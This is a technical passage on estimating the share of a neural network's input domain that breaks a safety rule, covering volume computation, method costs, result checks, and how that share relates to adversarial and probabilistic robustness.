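ε-ProVe, the program by Marzari and colleagues described in the discussion of sampling, replaces the proved output range of each box with the smallest and largest outputs among its random points. CROWN's range always contains the true one, while the sampled range always lies inside it, so ε-ProVe's guarantee is only statistical.

On the ACAS Xu network where plain sampling gave a violating share of about 0.75%, ε-ProVe took 27 seconds to find 2,462 safe boxes that together fill 97.47% of the domain. The boxes may still contain some violations, so this only shows that the violating share is at most about 3%, with 99.9% confidence. On a robot-navigation network with 22 inputs, ε-ProVe labelled 64.7% of the domain safe in a minute, while plain sampling estimated the safe share at 67.6% in 0.6 seconds.

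Marzari and colleagues also prove that the boxes cover a certain fraction of the safe set, but at their settings this guarantee requires the smallest permitted box to fill more than 0.5% of the domain. With five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, the sides of that box would be over a third as long as those of the domain. The theorem's bound is positive only if the safe set can be divided into boxes at least three times as long as the smallest one in every direction, and boxes that long would not fit in the domain. The evidence that ε-ProVe finds most of the safe inputs for ACAS Xu therefore comes from the comparison with plain sampling rather than from the theorem.

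## Choosing a method for a given number of inputs, and checking the result

Unlike plain sampling, the exact, randomized and bounding methods all slow down as the number of inputs grows, but for different reasons. The choice of method therefore depends on the number of inputs, the number of linear regions and how often the network breaks the rule.

### Volume in high dimensions

The table shows how much of the unit cube two bodies fill: the largest ball inside the cube, with radius 1/2, and a box with sides 1% shorter than the cube's.

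| Inputs | Ball of radius 1/2 | Box with sides of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 90% |
| 20 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 82% |
| 100 | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰ | 37% |
| 784 | 7 × 10⁻⁸⁹⁰ | 0.04% |

The ball touches every side of the cube, but in high dimensions nearly all the cube's volume is in the corners, outside the ball. The last column matters for certified bounds. An inner polytope with the same shape as the true violating polytope, but 1% smaller in every direction, covers 95% of its volume with five inputs and almost none of it with 784. With 784 inputs, even an inner polytope only 0.1% smaller in every direction covers just 46%.

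Volumes can also be too small or too large to store in double precision. If each of 784 pixels may vary by 0.01 in either direction, the domain is a box with sides of 0.02 and a volume of 0.02⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻¹³³². The smallest positive double-precision number is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, so the program stores zero, and dividing by it gives an error or "not a number". If the pixels run from 0 to 255 instead, the volume is about 10¹⁸⁸⁷, which is too large to store.

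Rescaling the inputs so that the domain becomes the unit cube solves half of the problem, because the volume of a violating polytope is then its share of the domain. That share can still be too small. A polytope a tenth as wide as the domain in every direction fills 10⁻⁷⁸⁴ of it. The program should therefore store logarithms. To add volumes with base-10 logarithms L₁, …, L_M, it takes out the largest one, L:

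log₁₀(V₁ + … + V_M) = L + log₁₀(10^(L₁ − L) + … + 10^(L_M − L)).

For two polytopes with logarithms −400 and −401, this gives −400 + log₁₀ 1.1, or about −399.96.

### What each method costs

The next table omits constants and logarithmic factors for randomized volume computation. The row for linear regions gives the upper bound for one hidden layer of 50 neurons.

| | n = 5 | n = 20 | n = 100 | n = 784 |
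|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact volume: vertices of a box | 32 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 10²³⁶ |
| Randomized volume, ε = 0.1: membership tests per polytope | 12,500 | 800,000 | 10⁸ | 4.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Linear regions, at most | 2.4 × 10⁶ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Input splitting: boxes after halving every input once | 32 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 10²³⁶ |
| Plain sampling, ±0.01 at 95% confidence: runs | 18,400 | 18,400 | 18,400 | 18,400 |

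**Exact volume computation** often runs out of memory before it runs out of time. In Bruns's cube tests, the signed decomposition needed 2 GB of memory for 24 dimensions and 127 GB for 28. He expects 32 dimensions to be possible on his server, which has 1 TB of memory.

The running time of **randomized volume** grows only polynomially with n, but it is still long at n = 784. With ε = 0.1, n³/ε² is about 4.8 × 10¹⁰ membership tests for each polytope, and each test takes mn multiplications. The image piece considered earlier has 1,819 inequalities, so mn is about 1.4 million. The total is 6.9 × 10¹⁶ multiplications, which take 80 days at ten billion per second. A program that skips the zeros in the box inequalities needs about 11 days.

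The 11-day estimate omits the constants. The earlier estimate was more than 40 years for an error of 5%, which becomes more than ten years for 10%. Long walks are the main obstacle, even before multiplying the time by the number of polytopes. By the lower bound that Liu and colleagues cite, a better algorithm could remove at most one factor of n.

**Enumerating regions** fails when too many neurons are unstable. The number of inputs matters less once it exceeds the width of the first layer, because the bound on the number of regions from that layer then stops growing. A small domain can leave most neurons stable, so a network may have fewer regions over slight noise on a 784-pixel image than a controller with five inputs has over a large domain.

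**Input splitting** gets harder as n grows. Zhang and colleagues point out that halving every input once already produces 2ⁿ boxes. Choosing the cuts well avoids most of these boxes, but not when hundreds of inputs matter equally. Neuron splitting avoids this growth but, like enumeration, scales poorly with the number of unstable neurons.

**Plain sampling** becomes expensive only when the violating share p is small or each run of the network is slow. It also compares well with randomized volume at high n. A network with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 250 neurons and ten outputs takes about 200,000 multiplications per run, roughly the same as one membership test for a single piece. Plain sampling needs about 1/(pε²) runs for a relative standard error of ε. Setting this equal to n³/ε² gives

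p = 1/n³,

whatever the value of ε. Even if the violating set is a single polytope that the program has already found, randomized volume takes less work only when p is below this value, which is 10⁻⁶ for 100 inputs and 2 × 10⁻⁹ for 784. The omitted constants push the threshold lower still.

### A decision procedure

1. Run the network on as many random inputs as time allows, for instance a million. If at least 100 of them break the rule, the relative standard error is at most about 10%. Stop here if that is accurate enough and only the number is needed.
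2. If there are no violations, run a formal verifier. If it returns UNSAT, the violating share is zero.
3. If the task requires a proof, the violating regions or a very small share, count the inputs that can vary, since fixed pixels don't add to n. Also count the neurons that are unstable on the domain.
4. With up to about ten free inputs, enumerate the linear regions and compute exact volumes. If there are too many regions, split the domain along its inputs and compute a bracket.
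5. With about 10 to 100 free inputs, enumerate only if few neurons are unstable, and estimate the volumes from random points. Otherwise, compute a bracket, trying neuron cuts as well as input cuts.
6. With several hundred free inputs, take the number from plain sampling, or from rare-event sampling if violations are too rare. Use polytopes to prove that parts of the domain are safe.
7. If the violating polytopes overlap, combine them with the Karp–Luby method instead of adding their volumes.

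These limits are rough, because a polytope's shape can matter more than its dimension. Bruns and Ichim call the number of inequalities beyond those of the surrounding simplex the critical size for their 119-dimensional election polytopes. One of these polytopes had only a few extra inequalities, and a laptop computed its exact volume in minutes. Similarly, if the rule cuts off a single corner of the box, the violating piece is a simplex, and a short formula gives its volume for any n. Removing redundant inequalities and counting the rest is therefore worthwhile before ruling out an exact method.

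For step 5, coordinate hit-and-run is a reasonable default after rounding. In tests by Ge and colleagues, it took 27 seconds to run ten million steps in 40 dimensions, while ordinary hit-and-run took 61 seconds. It also roughly halved the spread of the volume estimates on random ten-dimensional polytopes.

### How errors combine

Suppose a program estimates the volumes of M disjoint polytopes, each within relative error ε. Every estimate lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times the true volume, so the sum is also within relative error ε of the true total, however large M is. If the errors are independent and average zero, the relative error of the total shrinks as M grows. For example, if 100 polytopes have equal volume and each estimate has a standard error of 5%, the total has a standard error of 0.5%. A shared bias doesn't shrink, so if every estimate is 3% too low, the total is also 3% too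 low.

VolCE, the tool from Ge and colleagues, saves time on small polytopes by keeping its rough first estimate for any that seems to have less than 1/80 of the largest one's volume. This has little effect on the total when a few large polytopes hold most of the volume. If thousands of small ones do, the total depends mainly on the rough estimates, and any bias they share carries over to it.

Failure probabilities do add up. If each of 80,621 estimates has a 1% chance of missing its error limit, we should expect about 806 to miss it. To keep the chance of any failure below 5%, each estimate can have a failure probability of only 0.05/80,621, or about 6 × 10⁻⁷. Taking the median of repeated runs achieves this with little extra work, since the bound that gave 37 runs for 99% confidence gives 115 here. For M polytopes, the algorithm from Shaw and colleagues similarly allows each volume estimate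 a failure probability of δ/(2M) and a relative error of ε/12, and leaves the rest of δ and ε for estimating the union.

Subtraction can ruin a small share. Suppose the safe share is 0.999 and a program estimates it within 1%. The estimate may be anywhere from 0.989 to 1.009, so subtracting it from 1 gives a violating share between −0.009 and 0.011, although the true value is 0.001. To find the violating share within 10% this way, the program must estimate the safe share within 0.01%. For randomized volume, that is about a million times the work of estimating the violating set directly within 10%. (Counting random inputs avoids the problem, because the number of safe inputs determines the number of violating ones exactly.)

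### Checking the result

Computing the volumes of **bodies of known volume**, such as cubes and simplices, reveals wrong factors. An error that grows quickly with n suggests a missing factorial or determinant. For example, Normaliz reports *lattice-normalized* volume by default, which is 5! = 120 for a five-dimensional unit cube. The factor cancels when the volume of the violating set is divided by that of the domain, provided that both volumes use the same convention.

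Plain cubes are an easy test, so Ge and colleagues also used *shears*, which tilt a body without changing its volume. For a sheared ten-dimensional cube with volume 1,024, their sampling program returned 1,027.1. The exact program VINCI returned 1,023.86, presumably because of rounding. The test bodies should also be as thin as the network's pieces. Shaw and colleagues first remove redundant inequalities and look for hidden equations, which make a polytope flat. If a program returns zero for a polytope that isn't flat, linear programming can show the mistake by finding a ball of positive radius inside the polytope.

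**The safe and violating shares should sum to 1.** If a program computes them separately, a total below 1 suggests missed regions, and a total above 1 suggests an overlap counted twice. Ge and colleagues applied the same idea to single polytopes. They split random polytopes of 10 to 40 dimensions into two parts, then estimated the volumes of the parts and the whole. For each polytope, the sum of the parts fell within the 95% interval for the whole in 96 to 99 of 100 runs. This check can't detect an error that multiplies all three estimates by the same wrong factor. It is also a weak test of a tiny violating share, because a total accurate to 0.1% would not reveal the loss of a piece that fills 10⁻⁶ of the domain.

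**Plain sampling** independently checks the computed result. If the computed share of inputs that break the rule is p, N random inputs should contain about Np violations, give or take 2√(Np). StarV's result for property 2 failed this check. Bruns and Ichim compared three of their exact election probabilities with older results from random sampling, and the differences were below 0.0004.

Checking individual points can reveal more than comparing the totals. If the network breaks the rule at a sampled input that lies in none of the listed polytopes, the list is incomplete. The program can also draw points from the listed polytopes and run the network on each. If a point doesn't break the rule, some inequality is wrong, unless the point lies so close to a boundary that rounding explains the result.

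**Repeated runs** measure random error. If the results spread more widely than the stated error allows, the program needs more points or longer walks. Close agreement is less conclusive, as the thin strip example showed, so some runs should use longer walks and distant starting points. If the estimate drifts as the walks get longer, the shorter walks hadn't mixed.

A correct program can occasionally produce a large error. Shaw and colleagues set the permitted error to 10%, and the largest error they observed was above that. They had also set δ = 0.2, which allows one run in five to exceed the permitted error.

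**Recomputing a subset with exact fractions** tests for rounding errors. The subset can be a few dozen polytopes, including the largest, the thinnest and some chosen at random. This check is especially important for Lawrence's formula. *Practical volume computation of structured convex bodies* (2018) reports that floating-point results became very unstable above 30 dimensions in its application, which made exact fractions indispensable. A negative volume is an obvious sign of error. Another is a result that changes with the vector c, since the true volume doesn't depend on c. Running the formula with two different vectors is therefore a quick first test.

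## Whether the violating share measures robustness

The violating share can be the wrong measure even when it is computed correctly. People who ask for it usually want to know how *robust* a network is, meaning how well its output withstands changes to the input. *Worst-case robustness* depends on whether any permitted change breaks the rule, while *probabilistic robustness* depends on what share of the permitted changes break it.

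### The case for the measure

Webb and colleagues argue that a yes/no test is too crude for most applications. Their example is a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. It will almost certainly make some mistakes and be too large to verify, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether to deploy it. The violating share can rank networks that all fail the test. So can the distance to the nearest counterexample, but they object that this distance gives little information about how common counterexamples are.

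One of their experiments shows that a graded measure can track the effects of training where certification gives no result. They trained a digit classifier normally for 100 rounds, then for another 100 with a method that limits the worst-case loss for pixel changes of up to 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1). During training, they estimated the violating share around 50 test images. The extra training lowered the share for changes of up to 0.2, but for changes of up to 0.3 the share began to rise again after about 20 rounds. The training method can also certify individual images, but it ran out of memory at these two sizes.

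Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, criticise the usual worst-case definition as both too strong and too weak. It is too strong because it requires the same label everywhere within a distance δ of a chosen input, including points that would hardly ever occur, and too weak because it applies only around the chosen inputs. They propose drawing two inputs x and x′ from the distribution of real inputs. If the two are within δ of each other, the outputs should differ by at most k times the distance between the inputs, with probability at least 1 − ε.

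To check this, they would enclose the violating pairs in polyhedra and sample inside them, but they report no experiments. A pair of n-dimensional inputs is a single point in 2n dimensions, so checking an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, would be a ten-dimensional problem.

The violating share is easiest to defend as a measure of robustness for low-dimensional control. The inputs of ACAS Xu describe the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft, so most points in a sensible input box are situations that could arise. The violating share is the fraction of those situations in which the network gives the wrong instruction. The share is harder to defend for images, because a random point in the space of all images looks like static.

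### An adversary needs only one violating input

Suppose a classifier computes a score by adding up 784 pixel values, multiplying the sum by a positive weight w and adding a constant. It breaks the rule when the score is zero or less. Each pixel may change by up to r in either direction, so the domain is a box (also called an L∞ ball) around the original image. The worst change lowers every pixel by r, which lowers the score by 784wr. If the original score is half of that, 392wr, an adversary can break the rule by lowering every pixel by r/2.

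For random changes δ₁, …, δ₇₈₄, each uniform between −r and r, the classifier breaks the rule only if they add up to −392r or less. Hoeffding's inequality gives

violating share ≤ exp(−2(392r)² / (784 × (2r)²)) = e⁻⁹⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁴³.

Even this is far too high, because a Chernoff bound that uses the exact distribution of the changes gives (e^(−θ/2) sinh θ / θ)⁷⁸⁴ for any θ > 0, which is below 10⁻¹³⁹ at θ = 1.8. No feasible number of random samples would include a violation, but anyone who can see the weights can construct one immediately.

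The next table compares this classifier with two that use only one pixel. The margin is the original score divided by the worst-case shift.

| Non-zero weights | Margin | Smallest change per pixel that breaks the rule | Violating share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784, all equal | 0.5 | 0.5r | below 10⁻¹³⁹ |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5r | 25% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9r | 5% |

The violating share and the difficulty of attacking a classifier are not interchangeable measures. The first two classifiers are equally easy to attack, although their violating shares differ enormously. The third is the hardest to attack, but its share is far larger than the first one's.

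Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, prove how the two are related for linear classifiers. For a small fixed share of the noise to change the label, the noise box must be larger than the smallest adversarial box by a factor of about

(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) / √(w₁² + … + wₙ²),

multiplied by a constant that depends on the share. The ratio is 1 for a single weight and √784 = 28 for equal weights. In the example, a violating share of 1.5% would require noise of about ±11r, or 22 times the adversary's r/2.

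Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had already found the factor √n for Euclidean distances. Only about 1/√n of a random step's length points straight at the boundary, so random noise has to be about √n times as long as the shortest adversarial change. If an adversary can combine only k randomly chosen directions, the factor is √(n/k), so an adversary limited to 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times as long as the shortest one. The results extend to non-linear classifiers whose boundaries are nearly flat. On four image networks, the measured distances were on average within 10% of those the formula predicts.

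In one demonstration, the change consisted entirely of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes. The altered image looked the same as the original, but the network labelled it a pineapple. So accidental errors that favour a few directions could also be much more harmful than uniform noise of the same size.

Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the nearest counterexample may matter more than the violating share when there is an effective adversary, but many disturbances have no adversary behind them. For example, storing an image with fewer brightness levels adds rounding errors, which engineers often model as uniform noise in a box. The violating share uses the same weighting. Franceschi and colleagues found that most photographs could be reduced to about 3 bits without changing the label given by VGG-19, a large image network.

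A large share also helps an adversary. If p is 9.4%, someone with no knowledge of the network finds a violation after about 11 random tries on average. A program that has already listed the violating polytopes can compute both measures, since it can find the smallest box around an input that touches a given polytope by solving one linear program.

### Real inputs are not uniform

The inputs a network receives in use may be concentrated in one part of the domain. The two-input example shows how much this can matter.

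| Probability density on the unit square | Where inputs are most likely | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | everywhere equally | 9.4% |
| 4x₁x₂ | near (1, 1) | 26.8% |
| 4(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) | near (0, 0) | 0.7% |

If the input density is at most c times the uniform density, the probability of a violation is at most c times the violating share. For the second row, c is 4 and the bound is 37.5%. The bound is useful with few inputs, but it soon becomes useless as the number of inputs n grows, because c can reach 2ⁿ if the inputs are independent and each has a density of up to twice the uniform one.

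The better reply is to use the *operational distribution*, the distribution of inputs in actual use. Random walks can handle any *log-concave* density, meaning one whose logarithm is concave. Uniform, normal and exponential densities are log-concave, and so are all three in the table. The only change to hit-and-run is that it picks the next point on the chord with probability proportional to the density. The annealing algorithms described earlier can then estimate the integral of the density over the violating polytopes and over the domain. Dividing the first integral by the second gives the probability of a violation. For a mixture of such densities, the program can treat each one separately and add the results.

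Knowing the distribution is harder. Mangal and colleagues expect it to be unknown in most cases and suggest using a standard one, which they say still provides useful information. The range from 0.7% to 26.8% is a reason for caution about that suggestion. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimator for cases where the distribution of perturbations is unknown. A simpler precaution is to try several plausible distributions and report the highest probability.

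For images, choosing a different density may not be enough. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) models realistic data as a low-dimensional surface in a high-dimensional space, with many directions leading off it. A classifier can be right on the surface and wrong just beside it. The surface has no volume, so the violating share of the whole space doesn't depend on how the network treats realistic images. A log-concave density can't follow a curved surface, because the region where it exceeds any level is always convex. This is why studies of image networks usually measure the share in a small box around each test image.

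### The choice of coordinates and domain

Stretching or shifting the inputs doesn't affect the share, but a non-linear change of units does. Suppose the engineers in the two-input example record x₁² and x₂² instead of x₁ and x₂, as they might if they measured kinetic energy instead of speed. Weighting equal areas equally in the new units means using the density 4x₁x₂ in the old ones, so the violating share rises from 9.4% to 26.8% even though the network behaves as before.

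Rotating the axes of the box can also change the result. In the classifier with 784 equal weights, suppose the box keeps its side lengths but its first axis points in the direction that brightens all pixels equally. The sum of the pixel changes then has absolute value at most 28r, far short of the 392r needed for a violation. The rotated box contains no counterexamples, so the violating share falls to zero and a verifier returns UNSAT instead of SAT. Franceschi and colleagues note that both kinds of robustness depend on the axes for every such norm except the Euclidean one, so the objection applies to worst-case robustness as well.

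The violating share depends just as much on the size of the domain. In the two-input example, the share is 9.4% for the whole square, 18.75% for its upper half, 37.5% for its upper right quarter and 100% for the square where both inputs are at least 3/4. A figure such as 9.4% is therefore meaningless unless the domain is stated.

Comparisons between networks are less sensitive to the choice of input region. Adding a region where both networks are safe divides both shares by the same number, so their ratio stays the same. If every violation of network A is also a violation of network B, A is at least as good under every weighting. If each network violates the rule on a region of positive volume where the other is safe, some weighting favours A and another favours B. A program can tell which case applies by measuring the overlap between the two networks' lists of violating polytopes.

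### A small share and nearby violations

In high dimensions, even a small set can be close to most of the space, so a small violating share is usually not evidence that violations are far from most inputs.

*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) studies a simple case, a network that must tell apart points from two concentric spheres in n dimensions. The paper proves that any model that misclassifies a small constant fraction of the points is vulnerable to changes of order 1/√n. This follows from an *isoperimetric inequality*: among all sets that fill a given share of a sphere, a round cap has the fewest points nearby.

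On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of 1/√n. A cap that fills 1% of the sphere therefore starts about 2.33/√n above the equator, and half of the sphere lies within about that distance of the cap. For n = 784 the distance is 0.083, while two random points are typically 1.41 apart. At least half of the sphere is also this close to any other set that fills 1% of it. If the share falls to one in ten million, the distance grows only to 0.19. In the paper's experiments, several models had adversarial examples even though they misclassified fewer than one point in ten million.

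A similar bound holds for the unit cube. Applying the normal distribution function Φ to each of n normal random numbers gives a uniformly random point in the cube. The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.4, so this map multiplies every distance by at most that factor. The isoperimetric inequality for normal distributions then shows that if the violating share is Φ(−z), at least half of the cube lies within distance z/√(2π) of a violation. The table divides this distance by √n to give a typical change per input.

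| Violating share | Distance within which half of the cube lies | Per input, n = 784 | Per input, n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.93 | 0.033 | 0.42 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.90 | 0.068 | 0.85 |
| 10⁻¹² | 2.81 | 0.100 | 1.25 |

Two random points in the cube typically differ by 0.41 per input. The bound is therefore nearly useless with five inputs, where a small violating share may well mean that violations are far from most states. But with 784 pixels, even if only one in a million images breaks the rule, half of all images are within 0.068 per pixel of a violation, or about 17 of 255 brightness levels.

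*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) relates the error rate under noise around an image to the image's distance from the boundary. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ in every pixel, and the boundary is flat and at a distance s from the image, the share of noise that causes an error is Φ(−s/σ). An error rate of 1% puts the boundary 2.33σ away, while the noise has a typical length of 28σ for 784 pixels. Lowering the error rate from 1% to one in a million only about doubles the distance to the boundary. For networks trained on noise, the paper also estimated the error rate around each test image in CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs. There were still many errors around most of the images, so the errors didn't come only from a few difficult ones.

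These arguments apply only to networks that make errors, and they concern typical points rather than every point. In the cube, a typical point is a random pattern rather than a photograph. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a classifier for the two spheres that makes almost no errors, even on adversarial inputs. The classifier links pairs of points that are closer than a threshold slightly above √2, which in high dimensions includes nearly all pairs on the inner sphere and almost none on the larger outer sphere. High dimension alone therefore doesn't force a network to be vulnerable, but it does make a small violating share weak evidence that typical points are far from a violation.

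### Between the average and the worst case

*Robustness Between the Worst and Average Case* (2021), by Rice, Bair and colleagues, proposes a measure between average-case and worst-case robustness. It raises the loss to a power q, averages it over all perturbations and takes the q-th root, so the user can move the measure closer to the worst case by choosing a larger q. If the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the result is p^(1/q), where p is the violating share. For p = 10⁻⁶, this is 10⁻⁶ at q = 1 and 0.1 at q = 6, and it approaches 1 as q grows.

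In 2022, Robey, Chamon and colleagues proposed training networks to withstand most perturbations instead of all of them. Their method minimises the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average loss over a chosen fraction of the perturbations, those with the highest loss. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents this approach as a middle ground between average-case and worst-case training that needs considerably less computation than *adversarial training*, which trains a network on the most harmful perturbations that an attack finds.

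Later measurements are less favourable. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 229 networks trained with 13 methods. The table shows ten networks of the same design, trained on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack is a set of strong attacks. The violating shares are measured by adding uniform noise to images that the network labels correctly without noise.

| Training | Correct without noise | Correct under AutoAttack | Violating share, noise ±0.03 | Violating share, noise ±0.12 |
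|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 0% | 2.36% | 52.9% |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 0% | 0.88% | 29.5% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 0% | 1.33% | 31.7% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 0.32% | 4.5% |
| KL-PGD | 87.6% | 44.8% | 0.37% | 5.3% |
| PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 0.37% | 5.2% |
| MART | 82.3% | 46.9% | 0.44% | 6.1% |
| ALP | 74.0% | 48.4% | 0.73% | 6.8% |
| TRADES | 83.3% | 49.0% | 0.45% | 5.5% |
| CLP | 81.5% | 49.1% | 0.47% | 5.5% |

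The last six methods are versions of adversarial training. AT-PR adapts this training to reduce the violating share by looking for adversarial inputs surrounded by large regions of other errors. CVaR took 61 seconds per training round, compared with 22 to 36 for the six adversarial methods, so the claimed saving in computation didn't appear here.

All seven networks trained on attacks have smaller violating shares and higher accuracy under attack than the other three. Among those seven, however, the two measures give nearly opposite rankings. AT-PR, for example, has the smallest violating share but the lowest accuracy under attack. With both rankings ordered from best to worst, their rank correlation is −0.88 for noise of ±0.03 and −0.68 for ±0.12. The shares at ±0.03 differ by less than half a percentage point, so their exact order may not be reliable.

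The network trained on noise is the clearest reason not to use the share as a substitute for worst-case robustness. It withstands more than 99% of the mild noise but fails on every image under attack. The flat-boundary calculation shows how this can happen. A CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers. If noise of ±0.03 causes errors 1% of the time and the boundary faces a typical direction, an adversary needs to change each number by only about 0.0009 to cause an error.

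Zhang and colleagues suggest that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed at the share, because adversarial training already improves it. A later preprint, *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026), challenges this. Its method gives less weight to the most extreme adversarial examples during training. In tests of two network designs on two sets of photographs, the method has the smallest violating share at every noise level in all four combinations. It also always has the lowest accuracy under attack among the methods that use multi-step attacks in training. In one test on CIFAR-10, its share is 4.5%, compared with 5.7% for MART, but its accuracy under attack is 32.5%, compared with 51.3%. Zhao and Khastgir also co-wrote *PRBench*, so independent tests would be valuable.

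The choice of images also affects these comparisons. *PRBench* leaves out images that a network gets wrong without noise, because being "robustly wrong" is not desirable. Each network's share therefore covers a different set of images. If we count every excluded image as a violation, the standard network is wrong 7.4% of the time with noise of ±0.03, and the PGD network 16.5%. With noise of ±0.12, the figures are 55.4% and 20.5%. So the standard network is the better choice for mild random noise, even though its violating share in the table is larger.
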